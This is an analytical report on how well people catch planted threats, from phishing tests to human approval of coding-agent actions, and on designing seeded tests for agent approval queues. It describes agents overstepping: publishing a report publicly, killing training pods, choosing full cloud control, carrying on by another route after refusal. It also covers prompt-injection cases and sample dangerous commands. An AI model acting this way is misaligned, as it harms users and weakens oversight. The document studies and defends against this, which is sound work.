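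Hydari and colleagues also estimate that a click, together with the training page that follows, raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar cues. They attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. But before adjustment, people who had clicked the previous email were only about 11 points more likely to click than those who hadn't, so at the top of their range the click and the page would explain most of that gap.

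Chance produces many repeat clickers too. If everyone at UC San Diego Health had been equally likely to click on any given email, about 25% of staff would have failed at least two of the eight most widely sent tests by chance. The actual share was 25.9%, so a rule that punished people after two failures would have caught about as many employees even if all had been equally careful. Four failures are stronger evidence that some employees were more likely to click than others, because chance would produce them in about 0.8% of staff, but 3.5% failed that often.

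### Does the training work?

*Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the value of phishing training "hotly-debated", and three large randomised trials found little benefit. The tests can still be good measurements even if they train people poorly. If anything, a test that strongly changed behaviour would be harder to use as a measure, because each result would depend on the tests before it.

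| | Large company | Financial technology firm | UC San Diego Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Web page after failing a test | Lecture and quiz, with or without exercises, before the test | One of four kinds of web page after a click |
| Untrained group | Half of 14,733 | 462 of 12,511 | About a fifth of 19,789 |
| Result | 16% more clicks with training | 10.5% of trained staff clicked, and 9.8% of untrained | Click rate 1.7 points lower with training |

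At the large company, training may have backfired by making people feel protected. In a questionnaire with 151 complete replies, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Interviews for the 2024 study by Lain and colleagues also suggest this, because some employees had mistaken the test for a real attack that the company's IT department had stopped.

The financial technology firm's result is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The trial had only 462 untrained employees, so the true effect of training could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 3.5. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

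That benefit was small, partly because staff hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Ross Lazerowitz of Mirage Security, cited by the security company Sophos, objects that the study looked only at clicks, so it cannot show whether training made people report more. Rozema and Davis did measure reporting and found no clear difference, with 9.7% of trained and 8.9% of untrained staff reporting the test.

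In their 2024 study, Lain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training's content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. A company in Switzerland sent three test emails to 4,554 employees over about six weeks. Some employees who failed a test saw a training page. Others received only a warning, copied to their manager, that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group never learned that they had failed.

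Among people who fell for at least one email, 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 who saw the training page and 2 of 136 who received the warning. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content. The numbers are small, and the warning could also have worked because people feared their manager. But the result suggests that telling people they have failed a test makes them more careful for at least a few weeks. An employer would have to allow for this effect when measuring how staff behave on an ordinary day.

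### False bonuses and a false Ebola case

In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy tested employees with a fake phishing email that offered a $650 holiday bonus and asked for their details. The Copper Courier (2020), an Arizona news site, reports that about 500 people failed and that the company told them two days later to retake their security training. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of staff that year. It apologised after the story came out, and NDTV quotes a spokesman as saying "we need to do better and be more sensitive to our employees". Tribune Publishing, a newspaper owner, had apologised a few months earlier for a test that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000.

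West Midlands Trains, a British rail operator, sent a similar email in April 2021, thanking staff for their work during the pandemic and offering a one-off payment. The rail union TSSA, in *Anger over shocking Covid bonus stunt at West Midlands Trains*, pointed out that one worker had died of Covid-19 and demanded an apology and a real bonus. The union said about 2,500 people received the email, while Gahir (2021), in the ITV News report *Cynical and shocking*, put the number at more than 400. The company defended the test, saying that it had copied the language of real criminals and that government funding left no scope for bonuses.

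In August 2024 UC Santa Cruz tested its staff with a fake phishing email headed "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". The campus health centre posted *Phishing email with misleading health information* (UC Santa Cruz, 2024) the same day to assure people that there were no cases. A day later the university's head of information security, Brian Hall, apologised for causing "unnecessary panic, potentially undermining trust in public health messaging", according to Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site. He also regretted the email's harmful claim that the invented patient had caught the virus in South Africa. Alicia Riley, a public health researcher at the university, had reported the email and received a reply that began "Good news". She asked, "What kind of sick joke is this?" In *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, Hughey (2024) told staff that the test was based on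 a real incident and that the IT department was reviewing its processes.

Fake phishing emails can be hard to spot without being cruel. The ones that fooled the most people at UC San Diego Health were about holidays and the dress code. Rozema and Davis left out distressing stories, such as family emergencies, and their hard emails still drew twice as many clicks as the easy ones. Testers can fairly argue, however, that criminals do use bonuses and health scares, so a programme that avoids them may overestimate how well staff would resist a real attack.

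Even an inoffensive test can disrupt work. The large company in the 15-month study planned a ninth email, which imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive, but cancelled it after it confused staff.

### Should employers punish people who click?

The argument for penalising staff who fail a test is that a single mistake can let an attacker in. West Midlands Trains told staff who had clicked that "just one error can be enough to result in significant damage". In the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, people who received the warning copied to their manager failed fewer later tests than the control group, which gives some support for penalties. But the threatened penalty was only compulsory training, so the result is not evidence for the harsher measures some employers use, such as cutting off internet access or putting the person's job at risk.

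Lain and colleagues cite research that such penalties do more harm than good and add to staff fatigue. Security professionals quoted in CISO Series' *Should You Phish Your Employees or Not?* defend testing but want it to work like a fire drill. Matt Seitz, of the Santa Clara County Office of Education, treats a failure as a gap in the training instead of a fault in the employee. Emre Saglam, of the software company Anyscale, stresses how quickly people respond after a mistake and how comfortable they feel reporting it.

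Punishment could discourage people who fall for a phishing email from reporting it. In the 15-month study, only 6% of the people who fell for a test and saw no training page reported the email straight away. Security teams need more of these reports because they can reset a stolen password only once they know about the theft. Employers can also measure susceptibility without threatening anyone. UC San Diego Health, for example, assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment.

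## How often do people catch a dangerous action placed among an agent's requests?

An experimenter can hide a dangerous command among an agent's ordinary requests and count how many people refuse it. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, people refused the command 13.6% of the time. In two smaller experiments, where between a third and a half of the requests were bad, people answering one request at a time refused 45% to 76% of the bad ones.

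### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but weren't told which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

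The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar people and commands could plausibly be between 11.6% and 15.8%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

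| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A split of 800 to 6 is far too lopsided to be luck. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers had been equally likely to refuse any of the commands, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, which suggests that some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

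### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Either habituation or differences between people would produce this pattern. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned the number of prompts before the dangerous one, and a tester who approves without reading gets through more prompts in an hour. Suppose that, however long they work, 60% of testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and the other 40% catch 5%. If everyone sees the early prompts, the detection rate there is 17%. If only the second group reaches 50 prompts, the rate falls to 5% by that point, although nobody has become less careful.

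*Habituation at the Gate*, which followed the same code reviewers over several months, makes it likely that some of the fall is real. An experimenter could measure how much by giving everyone the same number of prompts and randomizing the position of the dangerous one.

### Nothing of their own to lose

The testers had no project or data of their own at risk. Someone who sees a command to delete a home directory on a temporary machine may reasonably decide that the deletion doesn't matter. In that case, their approval is weak evidence of what they would do on their own laptop.

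Anthropic can reply that the testers expected an evaluation and still missed the command. People usually take more care when they think someone is watching, as the hand-washing studies found. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the testers weren't trying, but a weaker one to the suggestion that they noticed the command and thought it harmless. Testers in a coding study may also have concentrated on their code because they assumed the vendor was judging it.

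The objection casts more doubt on the 13.6% figure than on the comparison with the classifier. If half of the 910 approvals came from people who noticed the danger and would have refused on their own machine, the true detection rate would be 57%. For people to match the classifier, 87% of the approvals would have to come from those who noticed the danger and would have refused.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the chart caption, which Willison quotes. A person who does not know what `rm -rf` does can read a prompt carefully and still approve it.

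Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody can tell whether about one tester in seven would nearly always catch such commands or every tester would catch about one in seven. An advantage of this design is that no tester could learn from an earlier test.

### The missing false alarm rate

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions included at least one block, so auto mode doesn't block everything. But a session can contain hundreds of actions, and the figure does not separate justified blocks from needless ones.

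The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous prompts, but we can't judge how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones without knowing how often they refused harmless prompts, and that figure is missing. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users do in ordinary work, their d′ would be about 0.8, a modest ability to tell the two apart. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts too, their d′ would be zero.

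Anthropic published the experiment in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. It built the classifier to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test made up of such commands would favor the classifier. The article doesn't list the commands or give the number of distinct ones. If there were only a handful, the experiment would still be good evidence about people, but weaker evidence about the classifier, which would have judged the same few commands repeatedly.

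Willison, who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to approve action after action. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files.

### Experiments that also counted needless refusals

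Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them bad. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look fine, and a reviewer can tell only from the earlier steps that the request breaks the user's instruction.

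The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different display:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
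| The same facts, with a sentence stating the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

People became better at telling bad requests from acceptable ones when displays were fuller, and more willing to refuse requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The final step only rearranged those facts, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests at that step, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

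Even the group with the short description refused bad requests at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two groups may have been equally good at recognising danger, with Anthropic's testers having a much higher threshold for refusing. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.26 who refuses 13.6% of bad requests would refuse only about 0.9% of acceptable ones. Research on rare targets would predict such a high threshold in people who see one bad request in a whole session. The people, tasks and commands also differed, so this is only one possible explanation. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend varying how often they occur.

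In Yan's study, 113 participants supervised the simulated day. The 34 who answered a request for every action refused 59.6% of the actions that exceeded the assigned tasks and 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each request.

For another 44 participants, a model approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. These participants had far fewer requests to answer and should have refused most of them, but they refused only 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the first group. In this experiment, removing routine prompts did not make people stricter about the remaining requests.

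The remaining 35 participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Salerno and colleagues cite the study's finding that people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead. That finding comes from this group, where people had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. In the other two groups, every excessive action required a person's approval, so all those that ran had necessarily been approved.

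Some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. This can be partly checked, because Yan had asked them before the simulated day began what they would want the agent to do in several example cases. In the group with standing rules, participants later received requests for 56 excessive actions that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them (43%). Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but that is a high rate for actions they had ruled out a few minutes earlier.

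The exercise took about 11 minutes and did not put anyone's real money or messages at risk. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them.

### Confident reviewers who miss the problem

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in the code an agent wrote rather than in its requests. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

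Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would have exposed few of these misses. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes when they did not, although part of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

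Skill and the choice of error both made a difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. The success rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a tester who used only one task could have concluded that people catch almost nothing or that they catch most errors.

Participants also fixed more of the hidden errors after seeing their results, going from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the next three, though practice may explain some of the improvement. In other tasks, the automatic checks failed visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This resembles the short-lived benefit of showing screeners a burst of targets, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

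People may notice even less when an attacker has taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants complete everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a job applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking of candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

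Of the people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% when an alert interrupted people's work and made them acknowledge it. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. The study also measured what people remembered noticing, not what they refused, so its percentages are not detection rates for approval requests.

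In Li and colleagues' study, technical experts did slightly worse than other participants, a result the researchers call an "expert's paradox". Among participants given a general warning, 6.8% of experts and 9.6% of others noticed something, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Results for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggest instead that technical experts do better.

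Supervision can still help, but it can also have side effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, without knowing that the study was about manipulative page designs. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. They also write that an interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them false confidence.

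None of these experiments followed people handling requests in their own projects. Interviews by Salerno and colleagues suggest that refusals in practice can also be less final than experimenters assume. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

### How obvious should the danger be?

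The commands Anthropic planted were clearly dangerous, so they should be easier to catch than many real ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files.

Tests of the classifier show how much the choice of items can change a score. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. Auto mode stopped 27 of 142 bad actions (19.0%) and 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%), so it did not distinguish bad actions from acceptable ones on these tasks. A language model decided which actions were bad, with some checking by people,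 and such cases are open to dispute. Even so, 19% is far below the 89% in Anthropic's experiment.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate also fell for attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use. The pilot did not test human reviewers.

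A fair test of people would need to include subtle dangerous requests as well as blatant ones. One of the incident reports concerned `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. The danger is in that file, which the approval prompt doesn't show.

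## How would seeded tests work in an agent approval queue?

An organisation could test its approval queue the way airports test screeners with projected threats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends feeding known-bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval stream. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says that leading AI companies have tested their automated monitors with planted flaws, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors.

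Forensic science is in some ways a closer model than airports. The Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped fake cases in among its real ones since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes what worked and what went wrong.

### Choosing what to plant

A tester who starts without a list of the kinds of bad action to cover will probably fill the library with whatever is easiest to write, such as `rm -rf`. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use a set of test tasks called SABER that divides harm into eight kinds:

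- tampering with code
- leaking information
- destroying files
- destroying data
- gaining unauthorised access
- gaining extra privileges
- connecting to outside networks
- leaving something behind that will run later

SABER also separates three causes: hidden instructions in a file, the agent's own mistake, and a user's request that turns out to be dangerous in that particular project. A library of seeded tests should include examples of all three.

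Test designers can base seeded requests on past incidents. Anthropic describes three actions that its classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs), which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The first and third would make the best test items because each looks like a step towards what the user wanted, and a reviewer can spot the problem by comparing the agent's request with the task.

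Each item needs a correct answer that people agree on. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. The most relaxed called 87 of them safe and the most cautious 45. Their overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were simulated, but people would probably disagree about many of the same actions. For cases taken from real activity, Reid and colleagues suggest that someone with enough time and resources should first work out the right answer. A tester could have two people do this separately and drop any item they disagree on. The score would then cover only clear cases, not ambiguous requests like "clean up old branches".

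The tester can also make a mistake when preparing an item. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a test sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

### Acceptable requests that look dangerous

A reviewer who refuses anything unusual will catch most planted requests without understanding them. To expose this, the tester should also plant acceptable requests that look alarming. Turan's set includes `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes packages the agent can download again, and a request to read `.env.example`, a template that normally contains no real passwords.

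Wu, Chen and colleagues pair each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes only files that the computer can rebuild, but the project's Makefile determines what it deletes, which could include the source code and its entire history. Automated checks that read only the text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins alike. A person would do no better unless the approval screen let them open the Makefile.

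Suppose two reviewers each refuse 80% of the planted bad requests and 2% of ordinary requests, but one refuses 10% of the acceptable lookalikes and the other refuses 70%. On the planted items, the first reviewer has a d′ of 2.1 and the second has only 0.3, even though they refuse ordinary requests at the same rate.

Reviewers may also answer with a question, such as "Why does this need to go to a public site?" Firearms examiners at the Houston laboratory can similarly call a comparison inconclusive. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that they did so in 225 of 529 comparisons that had a definite correct answer, and made no wrong identifications or eliminations. The laboratory accepted these answers because it had deliberately included poor evidence. In an approval queue, it is better to record questions separately from refusals and check how often the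 reviewer also questions acceptable items. If every question counted as a refusal, a reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by questioning everything.

### A planted request from start to finish

Suppose an agent has repaired a login page and wants to upload its work to a separate branch called `fix-login`. A test could run as follows:

1. The testing software decides at random whether to plant an item before this request. On average it plants one bad item in every 50 requests, at irregular intervals that nobody can predict.
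2. It holds back the real request and makes an altered copy from a template that the judges have approved. The copy reads `git push --force origin main`, which would overwrite the team's shared version of the code.
3. The reviewer sees the copy on the normal approval screen. Neither button is connected to the agent.
4. The software records the answer, the active review time and any pages the reviewer opened.
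5. The screen immediately says that this was a test and explains what was wrong with the request.
6. The reviewer then sees the real request and decides on it separately.
7. The agent receives only the answer to its real request.

Revealing the test at once matters because a reviewer who believed the request might shut down the agent, change passwords or alert colleagues.

The test also has to be harmless from the start. In January 2010, Slovak police hid plastic explosives in an unsuspecting passenger's luggage to test sniffer dogs. A dog found them, but its handler removed one of the two batches, left for another job and forgot the second, according to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*. The explosives flew to Dublin, where police detained the passenger and later released him, Fox News (2015) reports.

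Running a dangerous command and then undoing it would be riskier than disconnecting the approval buttons so that the command never runs. Caper, the approval system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, uses a similar form of undo. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there and restores the snapshot if an automated check finds a problem. Restoring the snapshot can't reverse effects outside the workspace, such as a sent email, so Caper also cuts off the network.

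The agent should never see the test, because it would have to respond to an objection to something it never proposed, and might change its plan. The result also has to stay out of training data. Otherwise, a developer who trained a model on approved actions would include every dangerous test item that a reviewer had missed. Reid and colleagues advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of any training signal, because agents could learn from them to evade oversight. Houston similarly uses an internal database to keep DNA from its fake evidence out of the national one.

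### Making a test fit the task

Airports can insert an image of a gun into the X-ray of almost any suitcase, but a fake agent request has to fit a task that may have run for hours. A request to delete a customer database would look absurd in the middle of work on a login page. Testers can make a fake request more plausible by altering a copy of a real one, so that it fits the surrounding task. In a central queue, they can also replay a whole past incident, because reviewers there often see requests from agents they know nothing about.

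A reviewer can fail a badly made test by checking the request carefully. Suppose the planted request is `make clean`, and the tester intends it to delete the source code. A conscientious reviewer opens the project's real Makefile, sees that the command is harmless and approves it, but the software records a miss. The tester therefore has to alter any supporting material the reviewer might check, such as the Makefile, or use only requests whose danger is clear from the request itself and the real task.

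Small inconsistencies gave away some of the Houston tests. Several kits had consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The handwriting on forms was also too neat for a police officer, so the staff who made the tests began writing with their other hand. By the end of 2018, analysts had identified 51 of 901 completed cases as tests, including 11% of those in the drugs section. In an approval queue, reviewers might recognize a test by an unusual style of description or a short delay before the request appears. Delays don't seem to have revealed tests at airports. All nine screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* said that nothing outside the image, such as a delay, gave a test away.

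Houston gives analysts a gift card for correctly spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. An approval screen could have a button for "I think this is a test", with a box for the reason. The tester could then fix the test items that people recognise and compare detection rates with and without them. Some people will recognise tests without saying so, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues expect tests to overstate real detection.

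Even perfectly realistic test items would cover only some kinds of bad action. Bad actions vary more than weapons in bags, because whether an action is bad depends on what the user wanted and who owns the data. A detection rate of 80% therefore applies only to the kinds of request in the test library. The right mix of items also changes over time because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the cases a monitor sends to people can change while its interface stays the same.

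### Who can have an individual score?

If 2% of requests are planted bad items, the time needed to measure a reviewer depends on how many requests they answer:

| | 200 requests a day | 50 requests a day | 10 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bad requests per day | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Working days to meet 30 | 8 | 30 | 150 |
| Working days to meet 100 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| Working days to meet 125 | 31 | 125 | 625 |

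A detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 30 test items and 8 points with 100. Airport screeners' scores needed 125 items on average to be reliable enough for comparing groups, and 214 for judging individuals. Approval reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, so the screener numbers are only a guide.

On that basis, a reviewer who answers 200 requests a day could get an individual score every quarter. At 50 requests a day, a score would take most of a year, and the agent and the reviewer might have changed by then. At 10 a day, it would take more than four years, so those reviewers can be scored only as a group. Twenty-five of them together would see 125 test items in 25 working days.

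It takes much longer to find out which *kinds* of bad action a person misses. If 125 test items are split evenly across eight kinds, there are only about 16 of each, and the margin of error for each kind is about 20 percentage points. A manager would have to pool the team's results to find such weak spots, even with reviewers who handle many approvals.

Some reviewers will always handle too few cases. In Houston, 11 firearms examiners completed 51 fake cases in five and a half years, an average of fewer than five each. Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts per week of agents' work, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If 2% of these were planted, the whole group would need almost two and a half years to read 125 planted transcripts.

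### When most bad requests are tests

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's requests are bad and the tester plants others at a rate of 2%. In every 1,000 requests, a reviewer sees about 20 planted bad requests and one real one, so about 95% of the bad requests are tests.

Planting fewer tests would reduce this share but make the scores useless. The tester would have to cut the rate to 0.1% of requests to make tests as common as real bad requests. A reviewer who handles 200 requests a day would then need 625 working days to see 125 tests.

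Reviewers who mistake a real request for a test might approve it because they think nothing will happen. If they refuse it, they stop the action but may never ask why the agent tried, for example, to send customer data abroad. When a reviewer refuses a real high-risk request, the system should say that it was *not* a test, pause the agent and ask someone to investigate. Reviewers also need to know that tests are never labelled as tests in advance. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could write "routine reviewer test" in the description and hope for a careless approval.

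The planted requests will probably also make reviewers more willing to refuse real ones, because they raise the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 2%. The measured detection rate therefore applies to a queue with tests in it. If the organisation stopped testing after three months, reviewers might catch a smaller share of bad actions than they did during the tests.

### Spreading tests over light and heavy workloads

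Turan's simulation shows why the timing of tests matters. It models a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of requests and then tires. If ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is their capacity, the chance that they catch a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The chance of a catch then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

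Turan used this to show that sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe. At a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to answer all 125 requests. When an automated guard approved the lowest-risk requests and sent the reviewer 64% of the requests, that fell to 42%, even though the guard let some dangerous actions pass.

The same formula shows how a tester could get very different scores by changing when the tests appear. Suppose the reviewer answers 100 requests in a day. The detection rate would be 100% if all the tests fell among the first 25 requests, and 20% if they all fell among the last 35. Tests spread evenly over the day would give the true average of about 56%.

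Turan's finding that more requests can mean less safety comes from a model, not a human study. Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect and chose the rate of decline without fitting it to data on people, and the finding follows largely from those assumptions. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but tiredness may not be the reason. This uncertainty is a reason to spread the tests evenly, which gives a fair average whatever the true pattern is.

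The simplest way to spread the tests is to give every request the same chance of being followed by one. Planting one test per hour would give too much weight to quiet hours. If a quiet hour had 10 requests and a busy hour had 60, each request in the quiet hour would count six times as much. The software should also record how many requests the reviewer had answered before each test, so that an analyst can compare detection early and late in the day.

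Test items take up some of the reviewer's attention. In Turan's model, adding two bad and two acceptable test items to a day of 100 requests lowers the average detection rate from 56% to 54%. Adding 20 lowers it to 50%. The model leaves out any benefit from keeping reviewers alert, so the real drop could be smaller, but this is still a reason to keep the rate of tests low.

### People who work alone

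A developer who works alone has no employer to run the tests and would recognise any they wrote themselves. The company that makes the agent could run them, because it controls the approval screen. At 10 requests a day, the developer would see about 50 planted bad requests in a working year. Their measured detection rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is perhaps precise enough to show them if they were missing most of the planted requests.

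The company could get a much more precise figure for its users as a whole. Testing 1,000 users once each would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But the company has a stake in the outcome, so an outside evaluator should choose the test items and publish the result.

Approval requests are also becoming rarer for these users. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A request that follows three blocks in a row is much more likely to be bad than an ordinary one, and the user has reason to be suspicious. A test planted among routine prompts would be weak evidence of how carefully people review such requests.

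### A programme for a team of six

Suppose a company has six reviewers who each answer 200 requests a day. Over a quarter with 63 working days, they handle about 73,000 real requests, of which 15,000 are high-risk. The team combines three kinds of evidence:

- *Seeded items.* Each reviewer gets an average of four bad and four acceptable test items a day. By the end of the quarter, each has met about 252 bad ones, which gives a margin of 5 points at a detection rate of 80%. The whole team has met about 1,500, enough to measure each of the eight kinds of harm to within 6 points.
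- *Re-review.* Every month, people with more time and information re-examine 300 high-risk approvals chosen at random. They also judge all the high-risk refusals, about 500 over the quarter. At five minutes each, this takes about 117 hours a quarter.
- *Telemetry.* The software records active review time, the pages reviewers open and the number of requests they have already answered that day. The company sets no targets for any of these.

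Writing the items would probably take the most work. Houston planned for about 71 fake cases a month in 2018, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Inserting requests with software takes far less work than preparing blood samples in a laboratory, but each reviewer still needs about 250 different bad items a quarter. The company would need templates that adapt to many tasks. It should spend the first month fixing faulty items, without scoring anyone.

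Before the programme starts, the company writes down what each result will trigger:

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The team refuses under 80% of bad test items and approves long, risky requests within seconds | Reviewers are not reading them | Slow the queue, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers |
| The team refuses under 80% but opens the right pages | The screen hides the problem, or reviewers lack the knowledge to see it | Improve the screen and train people on the kinds they miss |
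| Detection is at least 10 points lower after the 150th request of the day than before the 50th | Reviewers get tired | Shorten shifts or send fewer requests to people |
| One reviewer refuses under 75% of bad test items | Weaker performance, or chance | Check their items and workload, offer help and wait for another quarter |
| The team refuses over 20% of acceptable test items | Reviewers react to how requests look | Show more about what each action would do |
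| Re-review finds four or more bad actions among 900 approvals | Tests are easier than real bad requests | Stop relying on the scores and write new items based on the misses |
| Re-review finds any serious harm | A bad action got through | Repair the damage and investigate the agent |

The ways to respond to an overloaded team come from Reid and colleagues, who recommend setting a maximum workload per reviewer in advance. The thresholds are illustrative, and a company whose agents could cause more damage should set stricter ones.

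The 75% line allows for luck. A reviewer whose true rate is 80% would fall below it in about one of every 40 quarters. With six such reviewers, at least one would fall below it in about one of every seven quarters, so a single low score is a poor reason to discipline anyone.

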